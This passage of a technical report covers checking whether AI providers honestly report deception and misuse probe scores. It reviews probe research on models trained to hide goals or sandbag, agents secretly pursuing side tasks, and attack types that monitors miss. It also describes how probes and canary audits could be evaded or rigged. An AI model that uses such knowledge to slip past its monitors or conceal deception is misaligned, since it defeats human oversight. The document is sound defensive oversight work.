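How much deception a probe catches can depend heavily on its threshold. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained the best-known deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B and set the threshold so that 1% of the model's answers to unrelated, everyday requests scored above it. The probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers. When they moved the probe two layers later, it caught almost none in two insider trading tests, although it still ranked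 deceptive answers above honest ones reasonably well.

Cooney and colleagues later found that the paper's code did not match the paper. The code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all answers, when it should have used each answer's average score. After they corrected this, detection on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%, although the probe was the same. The error was unintentional, but a provider that wanted fewer alarms could make a similar choice and describe it as a technical detail.

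The probe also often fired on honest answers when the scenario involved deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that it partly responds to deception as a topic. A fraud department that regularly discusses deception would therefore get far more than 1% false alarms, so the negative examples have to include the department's ordinary work.

### Probes away from their training data

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on very simple data. The user asks the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, and the model replies with the same true fact either way. The probe still reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on role-playing, insider trading and deliberate underperformance on tests.

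Later results were more mixed. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five deception probes. Three scored 1.000 on data like their training data, but the best score on two other datasets combined was only 0.722. The probes did well on the dataset where honest and deceptive examples differed only in their instructions, as they had in training. On the role-playing dataset, where the answers themselves differed, the best probe scored 0.706, compared with 0.964 for the 2025 probe. The paper suggests that model size may explain the gap.

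Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and used the models' written reasoning to confirm that they held the belief while denying it. A probe built by the 2025 method had a median AUROC of 0.91 on models that had only been told to lie, but 0.75 on the trained models, where it did little better than guessing at its chosen threshold.

Kramár and colleagues trained the Gemini misuse probes mostly on short prompts, chose the thresholds using separate data, and then tested the probes on several kinds of attack. The table gives the share of attacks that each method missed.

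| Attacks | Linear probe, mean over tokens | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests hidden among code repositories | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn malicious gradually | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe misses one attack in seven in short prompts but nearly every attack in long ones, so a deployer that tested it only on short prompts would overestimate how well it works. The selected probe, which uses the sliding window, fixes the problem with long prompts but still misses 42.5% of the attacks rewritten as stories. A high detection rate can also mislead if nobody checks for false alarms. One design that adds up several maximum scores caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless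 long prompts.

In March 2026, the deception team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, reviewed the state of the field in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. The team was optimistic about reading models' internals, but considered how well probes work on unfamiliar data under-explored. It called for better ways to validate probes and for larger, more varied datasets.

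In October, Hollinsworth and colleagues, also at FAR.AI, published such a dataset, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Their probes read six layers and many tokens at once. On a test in which AI agents secretly pursued a side task, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, slightly above the 0.977 of the best language model monitor that saw only the agents' actions. The probes were still improving when the training data ran out.

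They also tested eight models that had learned to deny a hidden goal. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform in mathematics. That model may not have believed it had the goal, since the probe reached 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behavior. A simpler method worked about as well as the probe across the eight models. In this method, each model was asked whether it had been truthful, and its probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" were compared.

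These are the strongest results so far, but a deployer should not copy the detection rates into a contract. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same harmless examples they used for testing, which tends to overstate a probe's accuracy, and they warn that false positives may be a problem in real use. Their method also adds a question to the conversation, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and compares the probe's scores for "yes" and "no", so the agreed computation has to include the exact question, and any audit or proof has to cover the extra tokens.

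### Testing again after an update

A probe that passes its first test can fail after the provider updates the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small models, updated the models in twelve ways, and retested the original probes, covering 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update. Compressing the weights lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases, and no probe dropped below 0.70. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) lowered it by that much in 43% to 54% of cases, and about one probe in seven dropped below 0.70.

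The damage also depended on the probe's subject. The table gives the median change over all twelve updates.

| What the probe detects | AUROC before | Change in AUROC | Change in detection at 1% false positives | Cases where AUROC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10 points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −12 points | 21% |
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −7 points | 57% |
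| Requests the model should refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3 points | 8% |

The high-stakes probe's AUROC fell by only 0.014, but its detection rate fell by 12 percentage points. An auditor who tracked only the AUROC might well have approved the update.

The information usually survives fine-tuning, but the probe no longer points in the right direction. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. A cheaper repair needs no labels. The developer runs the same texts through both versions of the model and fits a matrix M that turns new activations into approximations of the old ones. In a smaller set of tests, this was enough to repair all 111 cases that needed it. For a linear probe, the repaired score is

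w·(Mh) + b = (Mᵀw)·h + b

which is the score of a new probe with weights Mᵀw. The provider therefore has to commit to a new version, and someone has to test it. Otherwise "repair" could be a cover for weakening the probe.

Duan's two models have only 2 and 7 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for frontier models. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern. Old probes did clearly worse after fine-tuning for refusals, and there was no comparable drop after compression. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites similar evidence for reinforcement learning, after which probes stayed effective in the domain they came from but deception probes from other domains got worse.

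Duan recommends retesting by default after any fine-tuning and doing spot checks after compression. The deployer can follow this advice only if it knows when the model has been updated, which it can learn from the committed versions. If the provider fine-tunes the model without announcing a new version, a spot-check audit against the old commitment should find mismatched scores.

### Proving accuracy on an agreed dataset

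A provider could also prove how accurate its probe is without showing the probe to an auditor. In 2024, South and colleagues demonstrated this for machine learning models in general. The provider publishes a hash of its secret weights and runs the model on an agreed dataset. It then proves that a model whose weights match the hash produced each output. It can publish all these proofs, or combine them into a single proof that reveals only the overall accuracy.

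Once the model is in service, a customer can challenge any answer, and the provider must prove that a model with the same hash produced it. Otherwise, the provider could prove the accuracy of a good model and serve a worse one. For a probe score, the commitment has to cover the probe's w, b and threshold as well as the model.

Once the provider has proved the scores, proving the accuracy takes little extra work. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, computing an AUROC takes a million comparisons if the provider compares every pair, while computing detection and false positive rates at a fixed threshold takes only 2,000. Proving the scores used to be impractical for language models. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one token from a model with 250,000 parameters. At the speed Solberg reports for FlashProve, proving the scores of 2,000 texts of about 1,000 tokens each would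 take roughly five hours on one GPU for a model with 400 billion parameters. The provider would need to do this only once per version.

The proof is much weaker evidence that the probe detects what it should if the provider knows the dataset before it commits to the probe. Suppose there are 2,000 labeled texts, and the probe reads one activation of 4,096 numbers from each. The provider can almost always find weights w and a bias b that score 1 on every positive and −1 on every negative, because this means solving only 2,000 equations in 4,097 unknowns. It can then prove that the probe has an AUROC of 1 on the dataset, though the probe may be no better than guessing on new texts. The provider would also have 2,097 degrees of freedom left, which it could use to keep scores low for one kind of misuse.

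Fixing the order of the steps can prevent this. The auditor first publishes a hash of the test set, so that it can't later pick examples to make the probe look bad. It reveals the texts only after the provider has committed to the model and probe. The provider then runs the probe on the texts and proves the results. South and colleagues suggest a related use of hashes, in which a company or regulator keeps a benchmark private so that nobody can train on it. Once the provider has seen the texts, however, it can fit its next probe to them, so testing the next version requires new labelled texts or hardware that runs the test without showing the texts to the provider.

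## Choosing and combining the checks

A labeled test set can show that a probe still works, but not that the provider reports the probe's real scores. The other checks test the reporting but can't show that the probe works, so a deployer needs a labeled test set and at least one other check. The table compares all the checks against the six claims behind a probe score.

| Claim | Canary inputs | Spot-check audits | TEE | Cryptographic proofs | Labeled test set |
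|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agreed model wrote the response | No | Only if the auditor also checks the choice of tokens | Yes | Only if they cover every layer and the choice of tokens | No |
| The score is for this exchange | In a sample | In a sample | Yes | Yes, if the statement includes the exchange | No |
| The provider used the agreed probe, layer and threshold | In a sample | In a sample | Yes, if the hashes cover them | Yes, if the commitments cover them | No |
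| The arithmetic is correct | In a sample | In a sample | Yes | Yes | No |
| The provider scored every exchange and passed on every alarm | In a sample, if the canaries deserve alarms | In a sample, if the deployer picks from its own records | Yes, if the TEE numbers its scores | Yes, if the deployer expects a proof for every exchange | No |
| The probe still detects its concept | No | No | No | No | Yes |

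The checks also differ in cost and in whom the deployer has to trust. The costs below are for a deployer that handles 1,000,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens a month and pays $3,000 for the model, at $3 per million tokens.

| Check | Whom the deployer still trusts | What the provider must do | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary inputs | The auditor who recorded the reference scores | Host a supervised session after every change, and allow test misuse | A few dollars in API fees, plus the auditor's time |
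| Spot-check audits | Whoever holds the weights and reruns the model | Commit to every exchange, keep records and open them on request | About $20 in computing for 6,000 exchanges, plus the auditor's time |
| TEE | The chipmakers, whoever controls the building, and whoever read the code | Serve every request from attested machines | $210 to $900 a month for a slowdown of 7% to 30%, plus reserved servers |
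| Cryptographic proofs | The designers of the proof system and its software | Run an integer version of the model and prove its results | About $15,600 a month for every exchange, or $156 for 10,000 |
| Labeled test set | The people who label the examples, and the auditor | Freeze each version and run the test on it | About 300 hours of expert labeling for 6,000 examples |

The proof costs are based on prices for Sable, which gradually leaks the weights, so they are only a guide for closed models. A deployer of a closed model who can run only two checks should probably choose the test set and spot-check audits. Audits work even if the provider knows exactly how they are done, but canaries fail once the provider can recognize them.

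### Three situations

The deployer needs the least help when the weights are open and a third party hosts the model. It can download the weights, compute its own reference scores and audit any exchange without an outside auditor. It could score all 1,000,000 exchanges itself for roughly $600 to $1,000 a month and ignore the host's scores. For a deception probe, it would still have to confirm that the agreed model wrote the response, which requires the host's random seed and exact software. A deployer without GPUs could ask for Sable proofs of the exchanges that worry it most.

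If the weights are closed but the provider is willing to cooperate, an auditor has to run the checks that the deployer can't. One supervised session can produce the reference scores for canaries and run the labeled test set. The auditor then recomputes a sample of real exchanges every month. If the provider can serve the model from a TEE in someone else's data center, the deployer also gets evidence for every score. If the provider owns the data center, the deployer should treat attestation mainly as protection against accidents and continue the audits.

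If the provider of a closed model refuses to cooperate, the deployer has no reference scores, commitments or records to check the scores against. It can look for contradictions between scores, compare them with those of a probe on an open model, or pool observations with other customers, but a provider that consistently runs a weaker probe may well pass all of these checks. The deployer can more easily test whether the scores are useful than whether they are genuine. Suppose the provider advertises a probe that catches 90% of misuse but suppresses half its alarms, so customers see alarms for only 45%. Twelve test prompts are enough to tell 45% from 90% with less than a 5% risk of error either way. A weak probe whose scores were reported honestly would fail the same test, but the deployer would have just as much reason not to rely on it.

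The provider can still defeat this test if it recognizes the prompts. The deployer can therefore add a review after a high unverified score but shouldn't cancel a review after a low one, because the provider has an incentive to report too few alarms.

### A monthly plan

Suppose the provider of a closed model is willing to cooperate but secretly dishonest. The model handles 1,000,000 exchanges a month, of which 0.1% (1,000) should raise an alarm. The provider reports a harmless score for a random half of these, so 500 exchanges, or one in 2,000, have a false score.

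By the canary formula, an auditor who samples at random needs about 5,990 exchanges for a 95% chance of finding at least one suppressed alarm. Only about six of those will have warranted an alarm, so nearly all the auditor's effort goes to exchanges that the provider has no reason to falsify.

Canaries don't have this problem, because the deployer can write ones that should trigger an alarm. Since the provider suppresses half of all alarms, five canaries have about a 97% chance of revealing the suppression. They should cover different kinds of misuse in roughly the same proportions as real traffic. If the provider suppresses every alarm about malware and none about payment fraud, five canaries about payment fraud won't reveal the suppression.

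The auditor also has to compare scores rather than verdicts. At the noise rate Khatri measured, an honest provider would produce four or five mismatched verdicts in 5,990 exchanges, more than the three suppressed alarms the auditor can expect to find. Comparing scores usually distinguishes suppressed alarms from noise, because a suppressed alarm tends to leave a much larger gap.

### If the provider recognizes the canaries

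The 97% figure depends on the canaries looking real. If the provider recognizes some of them and answers those honestly, the numbers change quickly:

| Share of canaries recognized | Chance that five reveal the fraud | Canaries needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 5 |
| 50% | 76% | 11 |
| 90% | 23% | 59 |
| 99% | 2% | 598 |
| All | 0% | No number is enough |

Sending 59 extra alarming requests a month might go unnoticed among 1,000 real ones, but 598 would raise the total by 60%, which would help the provider recognize them.

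The table assumes that the provider recognizes each canary independently, but one giveaway, such as an unusual account or a phrase that the deployer's staff always use, could expose them all. If there is a 20% chance that the provider has found such a giveaway, five canaries have about a 78% chance of revealing the fraud, and adding more can't raise that chance above 80%. The deployer can't tell from a month of perfect canary results whether the provider has found one.

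Audits avoid this risk, and the deployer can make them far more efficient by running its own monitor, such as a small open model that reads the text of each exchange and flags anything suspicious. Suppose it flags 10,000 exchanges a month, including 800 of the 1,000 that deserve an alarm. More than nine in ten of its flags are wrong, so it would make a poor alarm system, but it is good enough for choosing which exchanges to audit.

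The provider reports 400 alarms among the flagged exchanges and suppresses the other 400. That leaves 9,600 flagged exchanges without a reported alarm, and 4.2% of them have a false score. The auditor needs to recompute only 71 of them, instead of 5,990, for a 95% chance of finding a false score. The provider must commit to all its records before it learns which exchanges the monitor flagged.

The random sample is still necessary. A provider that has worked out what the monitor misses could suppress only the 200 alarms outside the flagged set, and then an audit of flagged exchanges would never find anything. A random audit would need about 15,000 exchanges to find one of these with 95% probability, which the auditor can spread over a year. A reasonable monthly plan would be:

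1. Send 10 varied canaries that deserve an alarm.
2. Recompute 100 exchanges that the deployer's monitor flagged and the provider passed.
3. Recompute 1,250 exchanges drawn at random from all traffic.

If the provider suppresses half of all alarms, the 100 flagged exchanges have a 98.6% chance of revealing the fraud in the first month. With the random sample, the chance is about 99%, even if the provider recognizes every canary. Rerunning the 1,350 exchanges costs about $4 in computing, so the main expense is the auditor's time.

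The auditor should split the flagged sample into weekly batches of 25, because the provider can suppress 500 alarms before being checked if the only audit is at the end of the month. The first batch has about a 65% chance of revealing the fraud, and the first two together have an 88% chance.

### What rules and proposals offer now

As of December 2026, none of the main rules or proposals on access to frontier models requires providers to report probe scores to deployers continuously, or entitles deployers to check the scores. Most cover occasional evaluations by specialists or regulators.

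The EU comes closest to continuous oversight. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to give evaluation teams "adequate access" to their most capable models, including activations "as appropriate". They also agree not to store or analyze outside evaluators' test inputs without permission, the protection that canaries need. After release, independent evaluators get free access to the most capable version, a version with the fewest safeguards, and the written reasoning of both where it exists, but the code doesn't list activations or probe scores as part of this access.

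Regulators can demand more access than a bank can. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and a provider that refuses risks a fine (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission can use this power to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, but a bank can't use it to check its own alarms.

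The Code does not settle how much access is appropriate. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can query the model, including versions without safeguards, and read its reasoning. The middle level adds the responses of safety classifiers, and the highest adds full access to activations, classifiers and filter thresholds. Evaluators at the middle level would see scores but have to trust them, much as a deployer does. They would need the highest level of access to recompute the scores themselves.

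Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies could reach the middle level today. OpenAI and Anthropic have shared classifier scores with the British and American government institutes that test AI models. But as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted the highest level on a closed model.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, adopted these three levels for a project that Google supported. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the security risks of each kind of access and recommends shared definitions, common security practices and regular revisions. It rates permission to modify a model's internals as the riskiest. Probe audits don't require that permission, because the auditor only has to read activations.

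Most of their suggested controls protect the developer, though, and some would hinder checking probe scores. They recommend reviewing evaluators' query patterns, which could expose canaries. They also want access to expire automatically, but a probe auditor has to return every month.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, makes the strongest case for sharing activations. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which it wrote with AVERI, cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The possibility of being in a test came up in the model's written reasoning 0.8% of the time, but probes and a tool that translates activations into text found unstated signs of this awareness 6.5% of the time. An evaluator who sees only text can't confirm the second figure. Apollo Research therefore asks companies to give outside evaluators activations, and in general the same access as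 their own teams unless the companies can show that it is unnecessary. Evaluators with that access could rerun a company's probes, but only during an evaluation.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which goes further than the California and New York laws, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An engrossed version of the bill, which may differ in detail from the signed act, gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The audit covers the developer's compliance with the law, including whether it follows its own published framework for catastrophic risks. An auditor might examine a probe that the framework relies on, but a bank's probe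 for false statements about fees would be out of scope.

Six AI companies have signed a voluntary federal accord with commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They have set January dates for the control standards, so it is too early to tell whether the auditors will look at probes.

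### What to put in the contract

Deployers therefore have to get access by contract. The contract should first define a numbered version of the system, with hashes of the weights, probe, layer, method of combining tokens, threshold and hidden instructions. Every reported score should include the version number, and every response should include a cryptographic commitment to the full record of the exchange. If one commitment per response is impractical, the provider can instead publish a Merkle root of the records every hour, as long as it does so before anyone chooses a sample to check.

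The contract also needs a retention period, such as six months, and a rule that a missing record counts as a failed check. Otherwise a provider could lose the records that would expose it. Storage shouldn't be a serious obstacle. At four bytes per token, the tokens from 1,000,000 exchanges a month take up about 4 GB, and activations compressed with TOPLOC would add about 8 GB. The provider must also keep the weights, probe and software of each retired version, because the auditor can't recompute old scores without them.

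The provider should announce changes early enough for a new supervised session, perhaps two weeks ahead. This has to include changes the provider may consider minor, such as compressing the weights, rewriting the hidden instructions or moving to different GPUs. Urgent security fixes can't wait two weeks, but they should get a new version number immediately. The deployer should then treat the new scores as unverified until the session takes place.

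The contract's audit clause should specify how many exchanges the auditor may open each month, how quickly the provider has to respond, and who supplies the random numbers for the sample. It should also let the deployer choose some of the exchanges, because otherwise the provider could insist on purely random samples, which would make the audit about 80 times less efficient. The Illinois bill bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer and forbids payment that depends on the result, and a private contract could copy both rules. The deployer also needs written permission to send canaries that look like misuse.

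Finally, the two sides should agree on the tolerance, the number of mismatches that counts as a failure, and what happens after a failure. They should do this before the first mismatch, because these terms will be much harder to negotiate afterward.

### When a check fails

A single mismatch isn't proof of fraud, so the deployer should save the request, response, score and commitment, and have the auditor recompute the score from the recorded tokens on different GPUs and with different batch sizes. Sending a failed canary to the provider again is much less informative, because the provider may recognize the repeated text and an occasional bug may not recur.

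If the mismatch persists, the auditor should look for mistakes on both sides. The reference score may come from an older version, or the auditor may have left out a hidden instruction or read the wrong layer. The provider may have sent the request to the wrong server, as Anthropic did by accident in 2025. A bug is more likely if the mismatches began right after an update or all come from a few machines.

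The direction of the errors can also help identify their cause. If noise were equally likely to raise or lower a score, ten mismatches would all be too low about once in 1,000 cases. Such a result is therefore strong evidence against such noise, but it doesn't prove intent, because a wrong bias setting could have the same effect by accident. Errors that occur only in exchanges that deserve an alarm are harder to explain innocently.

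The auditor should then draw a larger sample from exchanges the provider has already committed to, so that the provider can't alter the records. In the monthly plan, one suppressed alarm among the 100 flagged exchanges would justify checking 300 more. If the provider suppresses half of all alarms, the auditor will find about 12 others, but if the first was a one-off error, the auditor will probably find none.

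The deployer shouldn't wait for an explanation before it stops relying on the score. In this example, every day of delay means about 17 missed alarms. Until the matter is resolved, the deployer can send everything its own monitor flags to human reviewers, or suspend the riskiest uses, such as large payments. It should decide in advance how many mismatches will trigger these steps, because a company whose products depend on the model will be tempted to put off acting.

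The deployer should ask the provider for an explanation by a fixed date, with logs that the auditor can check. If the explanation is unconvincing, the deployer can demand a refund, end the contract and warn other customers. Regulators may take an interest if the probe is part of a published safety framework, since the Illinois bill prohibits materially false statements about following such a framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

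If the cause is a bug, the corrected version has to pass a new supervised session before the deployer relies on its scores again. The auditor should also rescore the flagged exchanges from the period when the bug was active, because the missed alarms may include misuse that is still going on.
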